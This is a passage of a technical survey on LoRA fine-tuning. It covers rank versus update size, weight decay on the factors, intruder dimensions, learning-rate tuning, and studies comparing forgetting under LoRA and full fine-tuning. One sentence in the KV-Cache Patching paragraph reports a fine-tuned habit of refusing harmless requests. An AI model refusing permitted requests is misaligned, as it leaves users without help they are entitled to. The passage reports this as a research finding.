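Weight decay and L2-SP allow every update to the weights but penalize large ones. A low-rank adapter rules out most updates, however small, and puts no limit on the size of the others. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known method of this kind, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA*. They intended it as a way to fine-tune very large language models with fewer computing resources, so any effect on robustness is a by-product.

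For a pretrained weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W = W0 + (α/r)·BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant. Training changes A and B and leaves W0 alone. The number r is the rank, which is usually far smaller than d and k. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W0 contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B together contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. When Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices per layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, the file they had to store for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

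A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts identical to the pretrained one. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG. The gradient for A is zero at first, so the first step changes only B. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, that step changes W by −η(α/r)²·GAᵀA, whereas full fine-tuning would change it by −ηG. The first step therefore uses only the part of the gradient that lies in the span of A's r random rows. Later steps can turn those rows towards more useful directions.

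For an input x, the adapter adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the layer's output. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into an output vector. At rank 8, only eight of the 4,096 independent input directions affect what the adapter adds, and the change in the output is always a combination of eight output directions. However, training fits both sets of directions to the fine-tuning data, and most real inputs, including shifted ones, have some component along the eight input directions.

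### Rank and size

Rank limits the number of directions in which an update acts, but not how large it is. For example, a two-by-two update with 10 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. An update with 0.01 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere has full rank and a norm of about 0.014. Rank-1 LoRA can produce the first update but not the second, although the second barely changes the model. A distance penalty would be smaller for the second.

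LoRA alone does not guarantee that the model stays near θ0. The earlier bound on how far a fine-tuned model's outputs can differ from the pretrained model's depends on the distance each matrix moves, and a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large. In practice, the learning rate, the length of training and any weight decay determine how far the weights move. LoRA may not restrict the direction of the update either. The earlier two-weight model has a single row of weights, so every possible update to it already has rank 1.

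### Weight decay on the two factors

Weight decay on A and B shrinks BA, which pulls the model towards its pretrained weights, but differently from L2-SP. An L2 penalty on the factors depends on ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). Many pairs of factors give the same product BA, and the smallest value of this expression among them is the sum of BA's singular values, known as its nuclear norm. The same relation explains why weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices during pretraining.

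Suppose the product BA is diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its nuclear norm is 5. The factors B = diag(4, 1) and A = I give this product with a penalty of ½(17 + 2) = 9.5. If the factors share the scaling equally, with A = B = diag(2, 1), the penalty is ½(5 + 5) = 5, and no other pair with the same product has a lower one.

Suppose diag(4, 1) is also the update that would minimize the fine-tuning loss, and that the loss is half the squared distance from it. With α = r and λ = 1, the limits lead to different results:

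| Limit | Resulting update | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | diag(4, 1) | 4.12 |
| Rank 1 | diag(4, 0) | 4.00 |
| L2-SP | diag(2, 0.5) | 2.06 |
| L2 penalty on the factors | diag(3, 0) | 3.00 |

L2-SP divides both singular values by two. The penalty on the factors subtracts λ from each and sets any that would become negative to zero, so it lowers the rank as well as the size. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives both results for a simple linear network. It also proves that, for any differentiable loss, a local minimum with the penalty on the factors is also a local minimum with the nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices of the allowed rank.

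This effect can restrict the update more than the chosen rank does. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) reports the rank of the best update at several penalty strengths. For sentence sentiment classification, the highest rank in any layer was 749 with no penalty, 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at 0.005 and 1 at 0.1. For an image dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 752 to 23 at λ = 0.0005 and to 1 at 0.005. A rank-16 adapter trained at the stronger settings would therefore leave most of its directions unused.

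Kim and colleagues also prove that, if a good low-rank update exists and the loss is well behaved around it, LoRA training ends either at the best update or at a poor one that uses every available direction and lies far from the best. They argue that training is likely to reach the best update when it starts from BA = 0 and uses weight decay.

#### Why AdamW only approximates the nuclear norm

The equivalence assumes that decay and the loss act on the factors through the same gradient. Consider one singular value s of the product, with √s in each factor, and let g measure how strongly the loss pushes s upwards. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, s changes at a rate proportional to s(g − λ), so it shrinks towards zero if g is less than λ.

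This comparison between g and λ fails under AdamW, which rescales the gradient but not the decay. A weak but steady gradient moves a factor about as fast as a strong one, while decay subtracts an amount proportional to the factor, which is tiny when the factor is small. In the diagonal example, AdamW can therefore keep a weak direction that plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty would remove. Kobayashi and colleagues still found substantially lower rank when they trained attention layers with decoupled decay, so the approximation is useful, but λ is no longer an exact cutoff.

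The connection between weight decay and the nuclear norm is even weaker in short runs. The penalty equals the nuclear norm only when the two factors are balanced, and LoRA starts with one factor at zero. Under plain gradient descent, the imbalance takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to fade, which is 25,000 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.0002 and a weight decay of λ = 0.1. At those settings, AdamW's decay shrinks the product of the factors by only about 8% over 2,000 steps, and the loss gradient may offset that shrinkage.

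*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) tests LoRA directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 on a small Shakespeare dataset for 500 steps. More weight decay lowered the ratio of the update's nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm, so the update was concentrated in fewer directions. For the effect to appear so quickly, the decay or the learning rate must have been much higher than in the example above.

Two alternatives make decay on LoRA behave more like decay on a full update. The first rescales the decay on each factor. Multiplying both factors by 1 − ηλ multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)², which shrinks it by roughly twice the intended amount. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) therefore multiplies each factor by √(1 − ηλ), and *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) adopts the same correction. The second alternative penalizes ‖BA‖² instead of decaying the factors. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized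 Neural Layers* (2021) reports that this gave better image networks than decay on the factors. In LoRA, this penalty would amount to L2-SP with a limit on rank.

### Intruder dimensions

A trained LoRA update also differs in structure from a full fine-tuning update. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Each singular vector is a direction along which the matrix stretches its inputs, and the matching singular value is the amount of stretch. The vectors with the largest singular values closely matched the pretrained ones after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA some of them resembled no pretrained singular vector.

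Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new vectors intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every pretrained singular vector is below a threshold ε. The pretrained vectors span the whole space, so an intruder must be a mixture of many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the pretrained vectors has a similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016, to each.

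In RoBERTa, a small language model trained on six classification tasks, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten singular vectors, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Low-rank updates probably produce intruders because everything learned has to fit into a few directions, so the change along each one must be large.

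The scaling constant α also matters. Models trained with α fixed at 8 were as accurate on the new tasks as those trained with α = 2r, but they forgot more, and their adapters had intruders at every rank, even very high ones. Across learning rates and training times for RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no clear relation to task accuracy. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59.

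Larger learning rates produce more intruders and more forgetting, so larger steps could explain these correlations. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore scaled down the largest intruder in each weight matrix after training. For a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, reducing these intruders to 30% of their size cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. For a RoBERTa model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, reducing them to 70% cut forgetting by a third with no loss of accuracy.

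This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting and are larger than the task requires. The comparison is less convincing. Scaling down neighbouring pretrained vectors increased forgetting, but damaging pretrained weights would be expected to do that. A fairer comparison would shrink the rest of the LoRA update by the same amount, because shrinking any part of the update moves the weights back towards θ0, which may reduce forgetting.

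### Would more directions reduce forgetting?

If a few oversized directions cause forgetting, spreading the same learning over more directions might reduce it. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, tested this with a penalty on concentrated updates. Their aim is almost the opposite of the effect of the nuclear norm, which leaves fewer directions in use.

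They measure the spread of an update by its effective rank. Each singular value σᵢ becomes a share pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 1 when a single direction carries everything and r when all r directions are equally strong. For diag(4, 1), the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the effective rank is 1.65. The penalty uses a simpler lower bound on the effective rank,

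(Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴,

which is 289/257, or 1.12, for the same matrix. The training program can compute this from A and B without finding the singular values, and it subtracts λ times the bound's logarithm from the loss.

Sawada and Goyal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. They applied LoRA to one matrix in each layer and measured forgetting by perplexity on held-out text from the Wiki part of a pretraining collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

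| Method | Effective rank | Perplexity on the new data | Perplexity on Wiki text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 512 | 265 | 4.38 | 15.5 |
| LoRA, rank 896 | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA, rank 896, penalty 0.01 | 668 | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| LoRA, rank 896, penalty 0.1 | 888 | 4.53 | 14.6 |
| LoRA with a limit on its norm, rank 896 | 583 | 4.40 | 15.7 |

The rank of these matrices cannot exceed 896, so the rank-896 adapters could represent any update. Plain LoRA still concentrated its update in far fewer directions. At rank 896, the smaller penalty improved both new-task performance and retention. But plain LoRA at rank 512 was already almost as good on both measures as the penalized rank-896 adapter, so much of that gain only made up for plain LoRA's unusually poor results at rank 896. At rank 512, the same penalty lowered Wiki perplexity by 1.04 with almost no change on the new data. The reduction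 was 0.34 at rank 128, and there was almost none at rank 4.

The experiments do not show that the wider spread caused the reduction in forgetting. Limiting the norm of the update gave nearly the same result as the smaller penalty, and Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Other results are also evidence against effective rank as the main cause. When they trained on Hausa alone, full training of the same matrices had a higher effective rank than plain LoRA (806 versus 341) but a worse Wiki perplexity (23.4 versus 21.1). In a separate set of Hausa runs, turning the penalty on only at step 400 of about 500 raised the effective rank from 341 to just 430, yet lowered Wiki perplexity from 21.8 to 19.8. Starting the penalty earlier roughly doubled the effective rank again but lowered perplexity by only about one more point. An experiment that fixed the norm and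 varied only the spread would settle the question.

Their measurements also complicate the explanation based on intruders. Applying a strict similarity threshold to all singular vectors, they found that vectors without a close pretrained match accounted for 94% of the total singular value after full training, 96% after LoRA and 97% after LoRA with the penalty. The penalized models forgot less even though these unmatched vectors made up a slightly larger share. This test includes many vectors with small singular values that Shuttleworth and colleagues' top-ten count leaves out, so both findings can be right.

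### Learning rate and capacity

Whether LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen language models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with enough rank reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps.

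Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, but has no adequate theory for why. A fit to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and preliminary evidence suggested about 15 for runs of under roughly 100 steps. Short runs need a higher rate because B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. The best rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, largely because of the 1/r scaling in LoRA's formula. In robustness experiments, using the same learning rate for both methods could leave LoRA undertrained, so that it seemed to preserve old behaviour only because it had learned less.

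*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting, based on more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants of LoRA. Well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Claims that a new adapter is better therefore deserve suspicion unless the baseline's learning rate was tuned separately.

Low-rank adapters eventually run out of capacity. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, they followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning at first, then learned more slowly, with the slowdown coming sooner at lower ranks. At rank 8, an adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 22 million parameters. If each parameter can store two bits, as earlier research suggests, and memorizing language data takes about one bit per token, then the adapter could memorize roughly 44 million tokens. Learning a general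 skill should take less capacity than memorizing the examples.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, needs far less adapter capacity. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits of information if each attempt yields one bit of reward. A rank-1 adapter for the same model has three million parameters, and it did as well as full fine-tuning.

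Besides rank, the choice of layers and the batch size also affected how well LoRA worked. Adapting only the attention layers at rank 256 worked less well than adapting only the feed-forward layers at rank 128, although both adapters had about 0.25 billion parameters. In some experiments, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to training a product of two matrices instead of one.

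### One vector per layer

Some tasks need even less capacity than a rank-1 adapter provides. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector to the representation at each layer. The vector is the same for every input and token. They compared it with LoRA on 18 language models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks.

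| Method | Mean accuracy | Trained parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.620 | none |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 | 0.04 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 | 9.2 million |

Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its mean accuracy by only 0.003. Full fine-tuning scored 0.718, but Thinking Machines Lab's results suggest that better training settings might close the gap between the two methods. Rank probably made little difference because the tasks contain too little new information. Thinking Machines Lab did find limits to LoRA, but it trained on much more data and measured loss.

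Gröger and colleagues propose, as an explanation of the result, that the base model already has the required ability and fine-tuning only activates it. They tested this by splitting the output of each trained rank-8 LoRA into its average over inputs and the part that varies with the input. The average alone kept 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing the average still left 61%, so the two parts overlap a good deal, and the average is often sufficient but not always necessary. The average kept 92% of the gain for rules the base model could already follow, such as copying the input, but only 74% for a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, which the base model could not have known.

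Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found a similar division with a different method. They fine-tuned three language models with rank-32 LoRA, then gave the unmodified base model the fine-tuned model's stored representations of the prompt. The base model usually took on habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. It mostly did not gain skills such as extracting structured records from text, which depended on the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing its answer.

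A small adapter can therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour, and its small size does not limit the change to the fine-tuning task. The shift adapter adds its vector to every input, including inputs unrelated to the task. Gröger and colleagues tested accuracy on the same tasks they trained the adapters on, so their scores do not measure how the vector affects the model's other behaviour.

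## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning on shifted and earlier tasks

Many people choose LoRA partly because they expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. The best-known evidence is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B further on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they used about 100,000 question-answer pairs and about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text in separate runs. They measured forgetting by the average score on three benchmarks of common-sense and science questions.

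At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned considerably less of the new subject than full fine-tuning but retained more of its performance on earlier tasks. It also limited forgetting better than weight decay or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Full fine-tuning produced updates with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, which may explain part of the gap in learning.

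LoRA may forget less only because it learns less. Any model that is trained less, for instance with a tiny learning rate, also learns less and forgets less. LoRA has an advantage in retention only if it forgets less than a fully fine-tuned model that has learned as much.

### Sweeping the learning rate

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models with about 123 million weights on 8 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on new tasks such as mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128. They measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on the web text. For mathematics, they tried four learning rates with full fine-tuning and five, mostly higher, with LoRA, and tested each 6,100-step run every 300 steps. This gave them about 80 fully fine-tuned models and about 100 for each LoRA rank, which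 they used to draw a Pareto frontier for each method.

For every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Full fine-tuning also had the better tradeoff when the team trained Llama-2-7B for one pass through a mathematics dataset and compared it with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The full fine-tuning runs used no weight decay, so their advantage didn't depend on it.

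This is compatible with the results of Biderman and colleagues, who compared the methods at one learning rate each, the best one for learning. Liu and colleagues reproduced the older result from their own Llama runs by choosing the learning rate with the best mathematics score for each method. LoRA then had a lower mathematics score and a higher general score than full fine-tuning. At smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA.

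As a hypothetical example, suppose full fine-tuning scores 60% in mathematics and 55% on general questions at its best learning rate for mathematics, while LoRA scores 56% and 60% at its own best rate. LoRA has learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning but has also forgotten less. If full fine-tuning at a lower rate scores 57% and 62%, it beats LoRA on both, but someone tuning only for mathematics would discard that run.

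Many users will therefore still see the older finding that LoRA forgets less. This will often happen when they tune only for the new task, because the learning rate at which full fine-tuning learns best also causes more forgetting. To get the better result from full fine-tuning, they need to measure forgetting during the sweep and accept a slightly lower score on the new task.

### Why a low rank might make forgetting worse

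Liu and colleagues explain their result through the inputs that each layer receives on pretraining text. Near a minimum of the pretraining loss, a small change in the weights raises that loss quadratically. With several simplifications, the rise caused by an update ΔW to one layer is proportional to

½ E‖ΔW·x‖²,

where x is the layer's input and E is the average over pretraining text. By this measure a large update can be harmless, provided that it produces almost nothing for the inputs that old text generates.

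The paper's title refers to a match between optimizers. Adam's steps change all the weights by similar amounts, so no single weight changes much. The change in any output is at most the largest weight change times the sum of the absolute values in the layer's input x. In models pretrained with AdamW, the layer inputs were sparse, with many values close to zero, which keeps that sum small. The inputs were less sparse in models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimizer whose steps act about equally in every direction of a matrix.

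In the GPT-2 experiments, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer, AdamW or Muon, always gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics, coding and general instructions. Plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning, so the choice of optimizer affects forgetting even when all weights are trained.

There is less evidence that this explains LoRA's weaker results. The paper's theorem compares optimizers for full fine-tuning and assumes a lot about the activations. Liu and colleagues add that LoRA's structure cannot fit the best update, but their formula allows exceptions. A low-rank update that gave zero for every old input would cause no forgetting, but LoRA cannot search for one because it trains only on the new data.

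A more direct reason why the lowest ranks did badly may be LoRA's random starting matrix. In a layer with two inputs and one output, trained on the single input (1, 0), full fine-tuning changes only the first weight, so the output for (0, 1) stays the same. Rank-1 LoRA begins by moving the weights along its random row A. If that row is (1, 1), the first step changes both weights equally, so the output for (0, 1) changes as much as the output for (1, 0).

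In a large layer under plain gradient descent, the first LoRA step typically changes the output for an unrelated input 1/√r times as much as for a training input of the same length, which is 50% at rank 4 and 9% at rank 128. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that higher ranks forget less for the same amount of learning. They did not measure this effect, though, and it can be only part of the explanation because later steps can turn A's rows towards more useful directions.

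### Three conflicting comparisons

Three other papers report conflicting results on whether LoRA causes far less forgetting than full fine-tuning, about as much, or more. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT on four language tasks in turn. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions it had got wrong. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on clinical guidelines. None of the three papers reports searching for each method's best learning rate.

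| Study | Learning rates | Learning, full / LoRA | Forgetting, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | 0.00002 for both | 64.5% / 59.5% final accuracy over all four tasks | 19.9 / 0.6 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Different for each, no sweep reported | 549 / 551 questions learned | 703 / 705 questions forgotten |
| Abonizio and colleagues | LoRA's not stated | 86.3% / 77.1% on open clinical questions | 4.7 / 7.7 points |

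(The question counts are totals over four datasets, and the clinical figures come from the larger of two training sets.)

#### The BERT sequence

Pandey's four tasks were, in order, judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. Forgetting is the accuracy on a task just after training on it minus the accuracy after training on all four, averaged over the first three tasks. The figures in the table come from five paired runs, and the difference in forgetting is far too large to be due to chance. Results for RoBERTa were similar, with 24.2 points of forgetting for full fine-tuning and 1.7 for LoRA.

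LoRA had learned little, so it may have had very little to forget. The published averages imply that accuracy just after training on each task was about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on average over the four standard validation sets, though the averages don't show which tasks LoRA learned. Even after losing 20 points on the earlier tasks, the fully fine-tuned model was five points more accurate overall.

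The shared learning rate is the likely cause. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and 0.00002 is an ordinary rate for full fine-tuning of BERT. Pandey also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights important for old tasks. At its strongest setting, forgetting was 15.5 points, much more than with LoRA, but final accuracy was 67.0%, the highest of the three methods. Those runs used different random seeds, so the comparison with the other two methods is approximate.

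Pandey attributes LoRA's stability to the frozen weights, not to the low rank. When he froze different shares of BERT, forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, and training only the classifier came close to LoRA. This is good evidence that low rank is not what makes LoRA stable. But a model with almost all its parameters frozen may forget less because it learns less, so the experiment has the same weakness as the main result.

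A separate test on GPT-2 partly answers this objection. With the pretrained layers frozen, mean accuracy was 67.1%, only three points below full fine-tuning, while the average representations of different tasks stayed far more alike (a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.894 under full fine-tuning). So freezing can keep representations stable without greatly reducing learning. This measurement doesn't show whether similar representations also preserve accuracy on old tasks.

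#### Matched learning on Qwen

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal learning. They sorted questions on general knowledge, medicine, science and common sense into those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. They trained only on the wrong ones, then counted how many of these the model now answered correctly and how many of the others it now got wrong. Rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers learned almost exactly as many questions as full fine-tuning on each dataset. It forgot slightly fewer on general knowledge (176 compared with 188) and slightly more on medicine (286 compared with 264), and the totals were nearly identical.

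This comparison is much fairer than one between a well-trained model and a poorly trained one, but it covers only one level of learning, and both methods used plain gradient descent. That optimizer did badly elsewhere in the same paper, where full fine-tuning learned only 549 questions with it and 1,937 with Adam. The number of questions forgotten was similar, at 695 with Adam. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that models trained with plain gradient descent forget unusually much for what they learn. LoRA and full fine-tuning might differ under Adam, which most people use, but the LoRA experiment did not include it.

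The paper also gives a reason to expect little from a rank limit. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new questions and g_old the gradient on the old ones. A small plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the old loss by about

−η·(g_old·g_new).

Training on a new task raises the loss on an old question when their gradients point in opposing directions. Yang and colleagues ranked the old questions with opposing gradients by the strength of the conflict. On general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of the third with the weakest. Forgetting was concentrated on particular questions, and LoRA's rank limit doesn't depend on which questions those are.

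Their method, Collaborative Parameter Learning, does use such information. The dot product is a sum over individual weights, so at each step the method freezes every weight whose term is negative and updates the rest. The model forgot none of the old questions used in this calculation. When Yang and colleagues held out half of the old general-knowledge questions, the model forgot 46 of them, compared with 110 under full fine-tuning, and learned one more new question (179 compared with 178). The method requires examples of what the model should remember, and computing their gradients takes extra computation during training, but unlike LoRA and L2-SP, it uses relevant evidence to choose which weights to restrict.

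#### The clinical guidelines

Abonizio and colleagues studied a harder learning problem. They collected all 178 official clinical guidelines of Brazil's public health system and used other language models to rewrite them as paraphrases, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers. A single model generated the smaller version of the training data, and four models generated the larger version, which had about 70 million tokens. They tested the new knowledge with true-or-false statements and open questions, and forgetting with five other benchmarks, which cover medicine in Portuguese, Brazilian university entrance exams and following instructions.

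| Training data and method | True or false (%) | Open questions (%) | Average on other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 27.9 | 68.8 |
| One generator, full fine-tuning | 69.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| One generator, LoRA | 67.2 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One generator, half general web text | 63.8 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Four generators, full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| Four generators, LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
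| Four generators, half general web text | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.3 |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on both clinical tests and on the average of the other benchmarks, with either amount of data. The other benchmarks measure retention of earlier abilities, not accuracy on shifted versions of the clinical questions, although Abonizio and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. The largest gap was in following instructions, where the model scored 79.7% before training, 75.8% after full fine-tuning on the smaller dataset and 68.6% after LoRA.

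Abonizio and colleagues suggest that Shuttleworth and colleagues' intruder dimensions are the cause. This is possible, but they did not look for these dimensions. A learning rate that was too high for the adapter would also damage old abilities, and too little capacity could explain why LoRA's deficit on open questions grew from 1 to 9 points with more data. The paper doesn't give LoRA's rank or learning rate for this comparison, so we can't tell these causes apart.

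Some runs included general web text, a remedy known as replay. Replay retained 0.5 points more than full fine-tuning on the smaller dataset and only 0.2 points more on the larger one, and it clearly reduced clinical knowledge. It may have helped so little partly because the web text was mostly in English, while four of the five other benchmarks were in Portuguese.

### LoRA among the adapters

The comparisons above use plain LoRA, but many researchers have proposed variants meant to learn more or forget less. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tested five alternatives with much better controls. They chose the learning rate for each method separately, trained with three random seeds and gave the methods roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. They did not test full fine-tuning, so their results show only how the adapters compare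 with one another.

DoRA, the variant closest to LoRA, learns the length of each row of a weight matrix separately from its direction. PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's product BA but initialize it with part of the pretrained matrix. PiSSA uses the directions with the largest singular values, and MiLoRA uses those with the smallest. OFT multiplies the pretrained matrix by a rotation, and HRA multiplies it by a series of reflections. Both leave its singular values unchanged.

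LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings: four of the six in mathematics, both in coding, and three of the four in which an image generator learned to draw a particular cat. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 20,000 coding examples, show the size of the differences, with forgetting measured as the rise in average loss per token on Wikipedia text.

| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Rise in loss |
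|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6 | 55.6 | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 54.1 | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA but gained the most on one of the two coding tests, so some of the difference is again a trade-off between learning and forgetting. But PiSSA also forgot the most in every complete comparison of language models at the same learning rate and size, and none of its runs reached the shared frontier in either language model or in the image generator. It therefore seems to be the only variant in this set that is a poor choice for anyone who wants to preserve old abilities. DoRA had higher mean task scores than LoRA in ten of fourteen comparisons, usually with slightly more forgetting, and the two are hard to tell apart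 for most purposes.

Even here, the learning rate could overturn the ranking. With the smallest adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA's mathematics scores were best at a high learning rate, but at that rate it forgot more than the other five methods. The ranking also depended on how forgetting was measured. Across 28 objects, LoRA changed the image generator's unrelated pictures less than OFT at all four sizes, but OFT had a lower loss on a standard set of images at three of them.

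#### Does preserving the singular values help?

OFT's designers expected rotations to protect pretrained knowledge because rotations preserve the geometry of the weights. Li, Lu and Liu show that LoRA nearly preserves the singular values too. For a small random update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the change in the singular values is typically about 1.6% of the size of the update, because almost all of the update rotates the singular vectors. In the largest LoRA adapters for Llama, the change was between 3% and 4%.

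They then reset all the singular values to their pretrained sizes and kept the new directions, and task scores changed by about one percentage point at most. OFT and HRA had no consistent advantage over the LoRA family, so the property they are designed to preserve doesn't seem to be what matters for retention.

Restoring the directions had a larger effect. For all six methods, restoring the pretrained singular vectors for the largest singular values reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring those for the middle or smallest values. In the largest LoRA adapters for Llama, this removed about half of the rise in loss but lowered mathematics accuracy by 27 points. On Qwen, it lowered accuracy by one point.

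The Llama result suggests that repairs such as shrinking intruder dimensions can sometimes reduce accuracy noticeably, although Shuttleworth and colleagues found almost no loss. The same directions can support both old abilities and the new skill, and then no edit to the finished weights will separate the two cleanly.

#### How common is proper tuning?

Li, Lu and Liu also reviewed 64 papers that propose adapter methods. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three values, and only nine repeated the training of both methods and reported the resulting uncertainty. Many of the others described their procedure too unclearly to show whether it was flawed. Still, the learning rate could account for the difference behind most published claims that one adapter learns or retains more than another.

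Of the comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning discussed here, Liu and colleagues' deserves the most weight because only they swept the learning rate for each method and kept all the runs. However, their main experiments used a very small model, and their test of a larger model covered only one subject. Pandey's result has the most striking numbers but is the least informative about how much each method retains when both have learned the new task equally well.

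### Accuracy on shifted inputs

A fine-tuned model may still perform well on earlier tasks but do badly on unusual versions of the new one, or the reverse. Results on forgetting therefore don't show how well a model handles distribution shift. LoRA has been tested less often under distribution shift than for forgetting, and the tests under shift show little evidence of an advantage over full fine-tuning.

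In the image experiments by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (the 2025 comparison of seven fine-tuning methods), OOD accuracy tracked ID accuracy, and full fine-tuning did best on DomainNet's shifted images. If this pattern holds, an undertrained adapter will score well on old tasks, because little has changed, but poorly on shifted versions of the new task, because the model never learned that task properly.

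Plain LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in the LARGO experiments, although it was only a baseline there and better tuning might close some of the gap. The FRAMES-VQA results don't show which method is better, because full fine-tuning of PaliGemma used only a tenth of the data that LoRA had.

Limiting the rank of an update may not generally improve performance on shifted inputs. The update that distorts features in Kumar and colleagues' linear model has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA adapter can represent it, and a rank limit doesn't rule out feature distortion. If LoRA helps in some setting, this is more likely because the weights moved less, which should help only where the pretrained model was already good on the shifted inputs.

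#### Attacked images and reworded prompts

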